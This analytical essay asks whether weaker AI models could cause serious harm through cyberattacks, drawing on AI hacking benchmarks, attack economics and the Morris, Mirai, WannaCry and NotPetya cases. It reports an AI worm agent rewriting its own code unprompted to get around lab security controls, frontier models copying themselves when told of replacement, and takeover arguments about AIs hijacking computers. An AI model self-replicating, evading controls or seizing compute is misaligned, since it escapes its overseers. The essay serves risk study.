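# Whether a less capable AI can still cause serious harm through cyberattacks

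## What do "less capable AI" and "serious harm" mean here?

The damage a hacker can do depends on both the hacker's skill and the victim's defences. An artificial intelligence (AI) system well short of the best in existence might therefore be able to cause serious harm if its targets' defences are weak enough.

*Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), applies this reasoning to human attackers: the harm depends on the openings in a victim's systems, the attacker's ability to use them and the attacker's motive. Guessing an obvious password takes almost no ability. Running attack tools that anyone can download takes a little more, while finding a new flaw and building a tool to exploit it takes a lot. The NCSC adds that even capable attackers often try the downloadable tools first.

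The AI systems discussed here are large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to write prose, code and computer commands. A model by itself only produces text, so it needs a harness to carry out an attack. A harness is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions so that it can act over many steps. A model working in a harness is called an agent.

### Three meanings of "less capable"

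People who call an AI weak may be judging it against other AI systems, against human experts or by the hardware it needs. These standards often give different results.

A model is weak relative to other AI systems if it is clearly behind the frontier models, which are the most capable in existence at a given date. This standard moves every few months, so last year's frontier model can be weak this year without having changed. So far, the models most capable at hacking have run only under their developers' control. Open-weight models are different because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them without the developer's supervision. They were four to seven months behind the most capable hacking models in mid-2026, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

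To compare AI with people, AISI sorts its test tasks by the experience a human would need. Apprentice tasks require roughly one to three years in cybersecurity, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten. A model first completed expert tasks in 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December of that year.

A model can fall behind the frontier and still match professionals. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten paid professionals with several AI agents at finding ways into a university's live network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's agreement. The researchers' best agent combined several models from mid-2025 that are now well behind the frontier. It came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, on a score that rewarded severe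 and technically difficult finds. However, two of its eleven reports were wrong, while eight of the professionals made no such mistakes. The harness also affected performance. OpenAI's GPT-5 beat half of the professionals when run in the researchers' harness, but only two when run in Codex, OpenAI's own harness.

Another measure is the hardware a model needs. Most AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and a single-GPU model is small enough to need only one. According to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), frontier models need too much computing power to travel inside malware (malicious software), and an attacker who rents one depends on a provider who can cut off the service. A small open-weight model can run on a machine the attacker has hijacked, where no provider can shut it off. These models are small only relative to frontier models.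 Guan and colleagues used one that fits on an Nvidia A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, which is a data-centre GPU rather than the kind found in a gaming PC.

A model can count as weak by one of these measures but not by another. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) describes a test in which models were told to break into a server and install a working copy of an AI model on it. The server had one easy flaw and no further defences. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model running on a single GPU, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs (33%), while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, succeeded in 81%. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's newest model in the test, had been released two months earlier and also succeeded in 33% of its runs. GPT-5, released in August 2025, failed all 47 times. Qwen3.6-27B was therefore weak by its hardware and in comparison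 with the best model, but it matched or beat these two OpenAI models.

The tie at 33% is approximate because Air and colleagues left out runs in which a model refused the task, gave the two groups of models different harnesses, and had the OpenAI and Anthropic models install a larger Qwen model instead of copies of themselves. That larger model needs two GPUs but succeeded in only 19% of its own runs, so even within one family of models, more hardware did not mean more success. The term "weak AI" works best for a system clearly behind the strongest of its day at attacking computers. Claims about human skill or hardware need to be labeled as such.

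### An ordinary break-in

MITRE, an American non-profit, catalogues fifteen goals that attackers pursue during an intrusion, but five stages cover the essentials. A target might be a firm of forty people with a website, a file server and a page where staff log in from home.

The attacker starts by finding a target, a stage that security specialists call reconnaissance. Often the attacker has not singled out the firm, and software is scanning large parts of the internet for any machine with a vulnerability. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines "vulnerability" to include weak procedures and controls as well as faulty software. A known vulnerability is a publicly disclosed flaw, usually with a repair, or patch, available; it endangers owners who have not installed the patch. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. A misconfiguration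 is an insecure set-up of sound software, such as a default password that nobody changed or a control page open to the whole internet.

The attacker then has to get into the system. One way is to use an exploit, which is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Another is to log in with a password that an employee typed into a fake login page after receiving a fraudulent email (phishing). Either way, the attacker gains a foothold, which is the ability to run commands on one machine.

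An attacker's initial foothold often comes with few permissions. According to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, attackers can usually explore a network from an ordinary account but need higher permissions to achieve their goals. Gaining those permissions is called privilege escalation. If it fully succeeds, the attacker gets administrator access ("root" on many systems) and controls the whole machine.

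The attacker then moves to other machines, which is called lateral movement. Stolen credentials (user names and passwords) help with this, and MITRE notes that they may attract less notice than an attacker's own tools. At the imaginary firm, the administrator password for the website may also open the file server and the backups. A worm is malicious software that automates this movement by copying itself from machine to machine without human help.

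Finally, the attacker does the damage, which may mean copying confidential files out of the network, wiping machines, or installing ransomware, which encrypts files so that their owner must pay to get them back. Some attacks skip most of this sequence. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker floods a website with traffic until it stops working, without needing to get inside.

A hardened target is difficult to attack at every stage because its owner has installed security patches, monitors the network for odd behaviour, and has divided it so that breaking into one part does not give access to the rest. The forty-person firm has probably done little of this.

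Small models have trouble with the sequence of steps in an attack. Guan and colleagues list typical failures: a model tries to gain administrator rights on a machine before it has a foothold there, repeats an exploit that has already failed, or loses a password from its working memory before it needs it. They designed much of their harness to correct such errors, so they tested the model and harness together. The same model could do much worse in a poor harness.

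### A scale of harm

Britain has two scales for grading cyber incidents. NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents* (2023) sets out the six categories that the NCSC and the police use, from an attack on one person (category 6) to a national emergency (category 1). The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent body, grades events from one to five by spread and cost. According to IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025), the centre counts every organisation that lost £1,000 or more in its UK operations and estimates the total loss. Its top category requires more than 136,000 such organisations and more than £5 billion in total losses.

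Both scales stop short of the worst outcome that people fear from AI. Four broader levels cover the full range.

| Level of harm | What happens | Nearest NCSC category |
|---|---|---|
| One firm's loss | A single organisation loses money, data or working time | 3 to 6 |
| Disruption of a sector | Many organisations in one line of business cannot work normally for days or weeks | 2 or 3 |
| National disruption or deaths | Essential services fail across a country, or people die | 1 or 2 |
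| Civilisational catastrophe | Essential services fail across many countries for so long that societies cannot restore them | None |

Attacks on single firms are very common, but most counts of them give little information about losses. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 43% of businesses, about 612,000, reported a breach or attack in the previous twelve months. The figure includes businesses that lost almost nothing.

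Harm to one firm can be hard to separate from harm to a sector. *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* (Leiserson, 2025) discusses the criminal intrusion that stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover for weeks, which the Cyber Monitoring Centre rated category three. The criminals broke into one company, but the centre's method also counts suppliers that lose orders as victims. When the company is a large manufacturer, the disruption should be classed as sector-level.

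WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017, is a borderline case of national disruption. It encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted the UK's National Health Service. The security consultancy IRM (2018) reports that the attack counted as category 2 rather than category 1 because nobody died.

Permanently losing its files might close the forty-person firm, which would be serious harm to the people who work there. So whether a weak AI can do "serious harm" may depend on the level, and an experiment in which a model breaks into one poorly maintained server is direct evidence only about the lowest. Small losses can also add up. If ten thousand firms lose £10,000 each, the total is £100 million, even though no single incident is large enough to concern the national government. An attacker with a cheap, mediocre tool and a long list of poorly defended victims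 could do this kind of harm.

### Who is acting, and on whose orders

Suppose a criminal releases a small open-weight model into a company's network with instructions to take over as many machines as it can. Here the AI is weak and a person has chosen to use it. The worm experiment by Guan and colleagues is evidence about this case, but its conditions favoured the attacker. They planted at least one exploitable flaw in every machine, and no defensive software was working against the worm. University security researchers also built the harness, and a criminal with the same model but less expertise might fail.

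An unskilled person using a strong AI is a different case, because there the human is the weak party. Bruce Schneier's July 2026 essay *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* compares such people to "script kiddies", hackers who ran tools that others had written and that they did not understand. Schneier, a security writer, argues that AI lets many more people carry out attacks without the skill, or the professional norms that people usually absorb while acquiring it. The essay documents no incidents. It also does not clearly separate this case from that of a less capable AI, since Schneier considers small open models just as good as frontier ones. However, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found even the best open-weight model they had tested to be far behind on offensive tasks.

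The difference also matters for prevention. A developer that runs a strong model on its own computers can train it to refuse, watch for misuse and ban users. In the test by Air and colleagues, GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs. Open-weight models can refuse too, as the larger Qwen model did in 77 of 124 runs. But AISI notes that anyone who has a model's parameters can often undo its refusal training with little effort.

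Another case is an AI that attacks without instruction. Air and colleagues distinguish capability, whether a system can copy itself to other machines if it tries, from propensity, whether it would try. They measured only capability, and every model they tested was acting on instructions. For propensity, they cite earlier experiments by other researchers, in which frontier models sometimes tried to copy themselves to another server when told that they would be replaced.

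The worm experiment contains a hint of something similar. Guan and colleagues saw their agent sometimes rewrite its own code, without being told to, to get around security controls in the laboratory network. But a person had set the goal and started the program, and the agent improvised only the means, so this is weak evidence that a small model would start an attack on its own. In December 2025, AISI reported no evidence so far of models copying themselves spontaneously; its tests covered models released up to October of that year.

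## Why might a weak AI be enough?

The case for worrying about weak AI has four premises:

1. Exploitable weaknesses are common.
2. Exploiting them takes little skill.
3. Copies of an AI are cheap to run and never tire.
4. The damage from a break-in does not rise in step with the sophistication of the attack.

If these premises are all true, a mediocre attacker can make up for its limited ability with numbers. But each premise fails for some targets, and versions of the argument have been about quite different AI systems.

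### Origins of the argument

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) describes "narrow AI viruses", which contain AI that is good at particular tasks but lacks general intelligence. Such a virus might write convincing phishing emails, search for vulnerabilities better than a person could, and adapt itself to many kinds of hardware. It could do this without fully understanding the language it wrote or being able to improve itself. The danger would depend on how many machines it infected and what they controlled, and a few would be enough to cause serious harm if they controlled nuclear weapons.

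Turchin and Denkenberger also thought that a virus affecting only one domain, such as military robots or civilian infrastructure, would not cause human extinction. Extinction would take many viruses at once, or one that could infect almost every computer and was designed to do as much damage as possible. If such viruses appeared gradually, antivirus companies might prepare for them and people could switch off the most vulnerable systems. Turchin and Denkenberger described possible scenarios and left estimating their probabilities to later work. Some of their worst cases also need hardware that does not yet exist in large numbers, such as billions of autonomous robots.

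In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could overpower humanity through their numbers, without superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond any human's. Training an AI takes much more computing than running it. He assumes a human-level system that needs 10³⁰ calculations to train and 10¹⁴ calculations per second to run. The computing used to train it could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore use the training hardware to run several hundred million copies for a year each.

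These AIs are far from weak, since each can do anything a remote worker can do. Karnofsky also assumes that they want to overthrow humanity and will work together. In an appendix, he considers a world where people run only a few such systems. A single AI might then hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit human allies and earn money to rent more machines. He calls this a big concern "given the current state of cybersecurity".

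Jim Babcock, a developer of the online forum LessWrong, argues that poor security gives even "infrahuman" AIs, which are less capable than people, an easy way to acquire computing power. An AI that its creators had judged manageable could break into other people's computers and use the extra hardware to become a much stronger system, which its creators would have decided not to launch. He points out that ordinary criminals already hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency, so the theft needs no scientific breakthrough. He would therefore protect software developers' workstations before phones and user data, although stolen user data can be a route into a workstation.

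Stealing computing power would help a weak AI run more copies of itself much more reliably than it would make the AI more capable. Running extra copies of a model, or running it for longer, does not change its parameters. To get a better model, the AI would have to train one, which requires data, expertise and fast connections between machines. A scattered collection of hijacked computers is poorly suited to that.

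The post *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that most stories of AI takeover assume a fairly competent civilisation, and so need a brilliant AI to beat it, while real organisations make basic mistakes. At OpenAI, according to the post, a programming error once reversed the signal that rewarded a model during training, and the team noticed only after the training run had finished because they had been asleep. The AIs the post has in mind are still slightly above human level in the fields that matter. One reader replied that a disaster that kills everyone is much less likely without superintelligence. The reader suggested that AIs that were good at hacking but bad at writing secure code might instead make the internet close to unusable, which would also stop most AI research.

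### Are exploitable weaknesses common?

The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* says that important systems are often misconfigured or run out-of-date software. It gives the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company, where in 2017 anyone on the internet could open a sensitive application by typing "admin" as both the user name and the password. A reader of the blog Schneier on Security (2026) noted that WannaCry and NotPetya, two destructive worms of 2017, used a flaw for which a patch had been available for months.

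The list of known flaws is growing quickly. Microsoft fixed about 570 vulnerabilities in its July 2026 update, 620 in August and a record 972 in September, according to Schneier on Security. Shortly before the September update, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and about a hundred other organisations warned in an open letter that system owners will have less and less time to install patches before AI-assisted attackers exploit the flaws. Customers who install the updates at once are safer than before, but those who never install them are left with more publicly known flaws in their systems.

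This premise would become false if owners fixed vulnerabilities faster than attackers could use them. If no vulnerabilities remained, even a perfect attacker would fail. AI can help owners make these repairs, and one reader of Schneier's July essay wrote that his team had just spent six months using AI to repair its own code. But the Center for AI Safety objects that better defensive techniques do not help people who do not keep up to date. The premise is about the worst-maintained machines, so it will probably stay true until repairs reach them automatically.

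### Does exploiting them take little skill?

Schneier distinguishes skill, which is knowing how something works, from ability, which is being able to get the result. For most of history, he says, the two words meant the same thing. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier considers this partly bravado, but says that any attack then required skill. Since then, software has increasingly let people get results without knowing how the underlying work is done. Reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its original code, was slow manual work until tools such as IDA Pro opened it to many more people. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* suggests that the search for vulnerabilities could likewise become accessible to more people.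 According to Krebs on Security (2026), a cybercrime news site, AI agents already let low-skilled hackers automate attacks around the world.

A commenter on Schneier's essay strongly disagreed with the emphasis on skill, arguing that what matters is how many badly managed devices are connected to the internet. If criminals can hijack a huge number of machines and use them to flood websites with traffic, it makes little difference whether an expert, a script kiddie or an AI assembled the network. This is a fair criticism of the idea that AI is what makes the internet dangerous, but it supports the argument that a weak AI might be enough, because it means the attacker's skill was never the main obstacle.

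An attack that takes many steps puts a weak AI at a large disadvantage, because even a modest lack of reliability compounds. Suppose an attack has five stages, all of which must succeed, and assume for simplicity that each succeeds or fails independently. A system that gets each stage right 95% of the time completes the whole attack 77% of the time. At 80% per stage it completes 33% of attacks, and at 50% only 3%. The same lack of reliability hardly matters when the attacker only has to log in to one exposed machine with a default password.

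### Are copies cheap enough to matter?

Before large language models, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research tried to explain in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* why most of the internet's roughly two billion users ignored security advice and came to no regular harm. Part of his answer was that there are far too few attackers to give each user individual attention. He called an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost. Mass phishing emails and worms are scalable, but most types of attack aren't because they need some effort for each target. For example, a criminal might research one person's job and friends before writing her an email.

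An AI could supply that effort. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models will let criminals tailor attacks to individual victims. Criminals could also attack less widely used software. A human expert might spend months looking for one obscure flaw in a product with millions of users, because the work pays off only if there are many victims. A model could look for thousands of easy flaws in products with only thousands of users each. The researchers used the best models of May 2025. Some of their attacks were still too expensive to run widely, but they expected costs to fall.

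Cheaper attempts also make it easier to choose victims, because a smaller share of attacks must succeed for the attacker to break even. Herley points out that an attacker cannot see in advance who is worth attacking. Let *d* be the share of potential targets that would repay an attack and *T* the share of attacks that must succeed to break even. When *d* is small, the attacker needs a visible sign that is at least *T/d* times as common among good targets as among the rest. If one target in 10,000 is good and one attack in 20 must succeed, the sign has to be 500 times as common among good targets. Very few tests are that accurate. By Herley's figures, mammograms are positive about 14.5 times as often in women with breast cancer as in women without it.

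If an AI makes each attempt so cheap that one success in 2,000 is enough, *T/d* falls from 500 to 5, and a test as good as a mammogram would easily be good enough. Lower costs can therefore make an unprofitable crime profitable, even if the AI is no better than a human at any part of it.

Several things could still limit the harm. Providers can cut off attackers who rent their computing power. Defenders notice attacks on millions of people, and other criminals copy them. In the summary of a talk, Herley adds that independent attackers compete for the same victims, which reduces the return for each. Similarly, if a thousand copies of a weak AI all find the same unprotected server, the owner loses only one server.

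### Does damage depend on sophistication?

One reason to think crude attacks can be as harmful as sophisticated ones is that the loss depends mostly on what the machine held and whether there was a backup. If an intruder encrypts a company's only copy of its files, the company is in the same trouble whether the intruder guessed a password or used a zero-day.

The argument that a weak AI might be enough would be wrong if most of the potential damage were concentrated in well-defended places. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) makes a similar point about criminals' earnings. Wealth is so unequally distributed that fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average, so a criminal who puts effort into each victim should ignore nearly everyone. If the organisations with the most to lose are also the best defended, a weak AI will take over many machines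 that hardly matter. According to figures Herley cites, criminals once paid only about $100 to $180 per thousand hijacked computers in rich countries.

That price reflects what a machine was worth to a criminal, and its owner can lose far more. Herley mentions the journalist Matt Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his accounts and then wiped several of his devices. He lost his digital records, but the attackers probably could not have made money from the attack even if they had tried.

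### Adding up many small breaches

A simple formula combines the premises:

*expected loss = targets tried × share with a usable weakness × success rate × loss per breach*

A usable weakness is one that this particular attacker might be able to exploit. The success rate applies only to targets with a usable weakness. The numbers in the following example are invented.

| | Weak AI, many targets | Strong AI, few targets |
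|---|---|---|
| Targets tried | 100,000 | 100 |
| Share with a usable weakness | 2% | 90% |
| Success rate | 30% | 80% |
| Successful breaches | 600 | 72 |
| Loss per breach | $50,000 | $400,000 |
| Expected loss | $30 million | $28.8 million |

The weak AI fails against 99.4% of its targets and still causes slightly more damage. However, this result depends on the inputs. If poorly defended victims lose $500 each instead of $50,000, the weak AI's total falls to $300,000. The formula also weights every dollar equally, so 600 firms with manageable losses can count the same as one hospital that has to turn patients away.

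The formula leaves out income, which matters to a criminal. Herley argues that an attack makes financial sense only if the average gain exceeds the average cost, counting failed attempts as well as the work of finding victims and turning access into money. Suppose the criminal behind the weak AI collects $500 from each of the 600 victims. The total is $300,000, or $3 for each of the 100,000 targets tried. If the criminal instead paid a worker $20 an hour to spend ten minutes on each target, the labor would cost about $3.33 per target and the attack would lose money. With an AI that costs 50 cents per target, the criminal would make a profit of $250,000.

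Turning access into money may remain the hardest part. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves who steal passwords need other people, called money mules, to pass the funds on irreversibly. Herley considered the supply of mules the real limit on this crime, and a cheap AI hacker would not increase it. However, his examples are mostly about home users, and they predate the gangs that now extort large ransoms from companies. His limit also does not apply to people who want to cause damage for its own sake, or to an AI of the sort Babcock describes, whose goal is the hijacked computer itself.

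### Trying again

A weak AI can attack the same target repeatedly. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a second attempt may take a different route. But if the model fails because it lacks knowledge of a necessary technique, it will probably fail again. In the extreme case, a 10% success rate means that the model always breaks into one machine in ten and never breaks into the others. Twenty attempts on a randomly chosen machine then still give a 10% chance of success. If the model breaks into a fifth of machines half the time and never breaks into the rest, its first attempt again has a 10% chance, and 20 attempts raise this to only about 20%. The average success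 rate across many machines is the same in these cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

Monitoring further reduces the benefit of persistence. Suppose the attempts are independent, but after each failure there is a 20% chance that the defender notices and blocks the attacker for good. The chance of getting in within 20 attempts then drops from 88% to about 36%.

When the AI attacks many targets, shared causes of failure make the attacks tend to succeed or fail together. A commenter on Schneier's essay argued that an enormous increase in unskilled attackers hardly matters, since a defence that stops one of them will stop them all, but acknowledged that if one can get in, so can the others. In the invented example, 2,000 machines have a usable weakness. If they all run the same software, and the AI either can or cannot exploit it, there is a 30% chance of 2,000 breaches and a 70% chance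 of none. The expected loss is still $30 million, but there is now a 30% chance of losing $100 million at once.

### Why not use a strong AI instead?

The comparison between the two AIs is unfair in one respect, because a strong AI could also attack 100,000 targets. With its 80% success rate and the same 2% of usable weaknesses, it would cause an expected loss of $80 million instead of $30 million. It would probably find more weaknesses too. Being weak is never an advantage in itself, so any reason to worry about weak AI has to come from cost, availability, timing and missing safeguards.

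The weak AI's lower price matters less if the attacker has another cheap way to find vulnerable machines. Suppose an attacker has $50,000, and trying a target costs 50 cents with the weak AI and $10 with the strong one (these prices are also invented). The weak AI can try all 100,000 targets. The strong AI can try only 5,000, causing an expected loss of $4 million. But if ordinary scanning software can first find the 2,000 machines with a usable weakness for almost no money, the strong AI can attack all of them for $20,000 and cause the full $80 million in losses. The weak AI's price matters most when the attacker needs the model to find the weaknesses, or when there are more good targets than the attacker can afford to attack with a stronger AI.

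A stronger reason is that weaker models are easier to get. A criminal may not be able to get the strongest hacking model at any price, but Schneier expects open-weight models to pass from person to person, as hacking tools used to. A small model can also run on a hijacked machine, as in the university experiment with a single-GPU worm.

Open-weight models trail the frontier by some months, which gives defenders time to use the stronger models to find and fix software flaws. Whether a weaker model is still dangerous when it is released depends largely on how many system owners have installed the fixes. The delay does little to protect a small firm that never updates its server.

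Nobody monitors a model running on a criminal's own computer. Schneier thinks that having models report malicious requests to the authorities "could buy us a few months at best", since capable local models will not report anyone. But criminals who find a way around a strong model's safeguards, or steal a copy of it, would have little reason to use a weaker local model unless the strong one was too expensive or too large for their hardware.

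## How much damage have simple attacks done, and how common are the weaknesses they used?

The example in which a weak AI costs its victims $30 million uses invented numbers, but past attacks provide some real ones. The Morris worm, Mirai, WannaCry and NotPetya contained no AI. Each followed fixed instructions, so the damage they caused indicates how much harm is possible without any reasoning during an attack.

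### The Morris worm (1988)

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet, which then consisted mainly of universities, laboratories and military sites. The computer scientist Eugene Spafford reports in *The Internet Worm Incident* that it spread to thousands of machines and disrupted normal work for many days. The usual figures of about 6,000 machines and a cost of between $100,000 and $10 million are clearly rough guesses.

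The worm used flaws in common programs on the Unix operating system. *A Tour of the Worm*, an analysis of a decompiled copy, describes weaknesses in finger, which looked up information about users, and sendmail, which delivered email. The worm also guessed passwords. Better passwords would have prevented this, but administrators had no ready-made fix for the software flaws. Programmers at Berkeley and other universities analysed the worm and sent out fixes over the following days, while many sites disconnected their machines. Much of the disruption came from a misjudgement by Morris, who let the worm reinfect machines that already had it. Some ended up running so many copies that they could do nothing else.

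### Mirai (2016)

Mirai used a simpler method. It searched the internet for home routers, cameras and similar devices, and tried to log in with their factory-set passwords. It took over nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and had about 600,000 at its peak in November 2016, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. The devices formed a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that its controller could use together for denial-of-service attacks.

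The French hosting company OVH reported an attack of more than one terabit per second, then the largest on public record, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. Mirai also temporarily crippled the Krebs on Security site and Dyn, which directed internet traffic to many well-known websites. The attackers used other people's cameras, which had weak passwords, so they did not need to find a weak password at any of these targets. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, concluded that a beginner's methods can capture enough cheap devices to endanger even very well-protected organisations.

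Many owners could have changed the default password on the day they bought the device, without needing a patch. Others could not, because the maker had built the password permanently into the software. The total cost is unknown because the losses were spread across many websites and their customers.

Mirai had shrunk to about 100,000 devices by the end of February 2017, while rival versions competed for the same machines. Its three original creators pleaded guilty in a US court that December, but other attackers kept using the method. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the American telecoms company, mentions a botnet called Aisuru that launched an attack of 29.7 terabits per second in October 2025. Aisuru used about 300,000 devices, half of Mirai's peak, and its attack was almost thirty times the size of the one OVH reported.

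### WannaCry (2017)

On 12 May 2017, WannaCry began encrypting files on Windows computers and demanding a ransom. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), the UK National Audit Office's review of the attack's effect on the National Health Service (NHS) in England.

The worm exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that organisations use to share files internally, so it could move between machines without anyone opening an email. Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March, 59 days before the attack. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national computer systems, sent alerts about it on 17 March and 28 April. Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7 and could have had the patch. A minority ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft no longer issued patches. Properly managed firewalls would have protected both groups.

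The WannaCry worm disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, but it locked devices at only 34 of them. The others had shut down systems as a precaution or could not get records and test results from infected neighbouring trusts. NHS England estimated that hospitals cancelled about 19,500 appointments, and five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The worm infected only 1% of the NHS's diagnostic equipment. Much of the disruption came from how hospitals depended on one another and how they reacted, which supports the premise that an attack's damage is not proportional to its sophistication.

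The NHS had not calculated the cost of the attack when the auditors reported. A year later, the government estimated it at about £92 million. Amyas Morse, who headed the National Audit Office, called the attack "relatively unsophisticated" and preventable in a statement included in *NHS cyber attack*, a page from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

A security researcher stopped WannaCry on its first evening by registering a web address. The program tried to contact that address before locking a machine, and shut down if it got an answer. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in two regions that the worm had reached early in the day, so the damage in England might have been much greater if the researcher had acted a day later.

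### NotPetya (2017)

NotPetya appeared about six weeks later, on 27 June. The attackers sent it out in an update to MeDoc, accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes. About 80% of the affected systems were in Ukraine, according to *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in a legal reference work from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre. But it also got into the worldwide networks of foreign companies through their Ukrainian offices.

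Inside a network, NotPetya spread using EternalBlue, the same Windows exploit as WannaCry. The patch for it was 105 days old by then. CISA lists three other methods NotPetya used to spread, two of which relied on Windows' own administration tools. Patching most of a network was not enough, because the worm could steal an administrator's password from one machine and use it to log in to patched ones.

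The attackers behind NotPetya demanded $300 from each victim, but the malware had overwritten the part of the disk that a computer needs to start up, so paying rarely helped. E&E News' *White House pins ‘reckless’ cyberattack on Russia* reported that experts had concluded the attackers wanted destruction rather than money. The US government blamed the Russian military and called NotPetya the "most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history", according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018).

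The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion, but that figure is much less certain than the losses of individual companies. An early tally of company-reported losses came to $1.2 billion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which expected the real total to be much higher. The drug company Merck later put its damage at $870 million, and the shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million. There is no authoritative count of infected machines. The outbreak faded after the worm had run through the networks it could reach, with no kill-switch to stop it sooner. Victims had to rebuild their systems, and Maersk alone replaced thousands of computers.

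### How much of the skill was borrowed?

None of these programs could make a plan, understand an error message or think of another way in. This supports the argument that a weak AI might be enough, because attacks sometimes need no intelligence while they are running. But people, some of them experts, had done the thinking beforehand. According to CCDCOE, the US National Security Agency possibly developed EternalBlue. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked it in April 2017, and others then used it.

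| Attack | What the attackers reused | What they had to do themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Knowledge of how badly people choose passwords | Turn flaws in several programs into working exploits and build the worm |
| Mirai | Factory passwords | Write software to scan, log in and control the devices |
| WannaCry | EternalBlue | Combine the exploit with ransomware and make it spread |
| NotPetya | EternalBlue, a second leaked exploit and Windows' own tools | Get into a software supplier's update system and combine several ways of spreading |

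NotPetya is poor evidence that unskilled attackers can do great damage. A military organisation planned the operation and got in through a trusted supplier, although the $10 billion in damage is sometimes attributed to a missing patch. Morris, who wrote the 1988 worm, was not unskilled by the standards of the time either.

WannaCry's creators started with a finished exploit, EternalBlue. They made a serious mistake with the kill switch and still caused disruption around the world. A weak AI that could download and run public exploits would be in a similar position, but only while other people kept publishing suitable ones. EternalBlue worked over a network, needed no click from the victim and affected versions of Windows used in offices worldwide. Such exploits are rare, and an AI that could discover one unaided would no longer be weak.

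Mirai is the best support for the argument because it needed no secret exploit. It did take competent programmers to write, but after they published the source code in 2016, other criminals could run their own versions with much less effort.

These four cases are also a biased sample, because they are famous for being so large. Many other worms and botnets did little damage, so the four can't be used to estimate how often a crude attack turns into a disaster. They show that low skill can be enough, but not that a weak AI would add anything to what a fixed program can already do. It would add something only where a fixed program fails, for example on a network where each machine has a different weakness.

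### How do intruders get in today?

Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries from the year to October 2025. Another large source, *M-Trends 2026*, draws on investigations carried out in 2025 by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. SecurityWeek gives Mandiant's breakdown of how intruders got in. Verizon and Mandiant define some categories differently, so only the broad pattern is comparable.

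| Way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a vulnerability | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing by email (Verizon also counts text messages) | 16% | 6% |
| Deceiving someone in conversation, often by phone | 6% | 11% |
| Stolen or guessed credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Access left over from an earlier break-in | Not listed | 10% |

These Verizon figures count only the first step of each breach, so they understate the role of passwords. Attackers abused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches. The share of breaches that began with credentials fell from 22% the year before, partly because of a new category for deception in conversation. Without that category, the share would have been 16%.

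The share of breaches that involved exploited vulnerabilities rose from 20% to 31%. Those figures combine attacks on flaws that had been public for years with attacks that used zero-days, so the rise does not mean that attacks became easier. Some of the year's large campaigns used zero-days, including one in Microsoft's SharePoint software that let Chinese groups into hundreds of valuable networks. A weak AI could not have found that flaw.

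Verizon's and Mandiant's figures both cover only attacks that succeeded. Verizon's data includes an attack only if somebody noticed it and the details reached one of the company's contributors. Ransomware may be overrepresented because so many samples of it are available. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) covers only targeted attacks that its own consultants investigated, and its percentages leave out cases where they could not identify how the attacker got in, as Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes. A forty-person firm is unlikely to hire Mandiant and is more likely to resemble the small and medium-sized businesses in Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), where 26% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, 13% with credentials and 9% with phishing.

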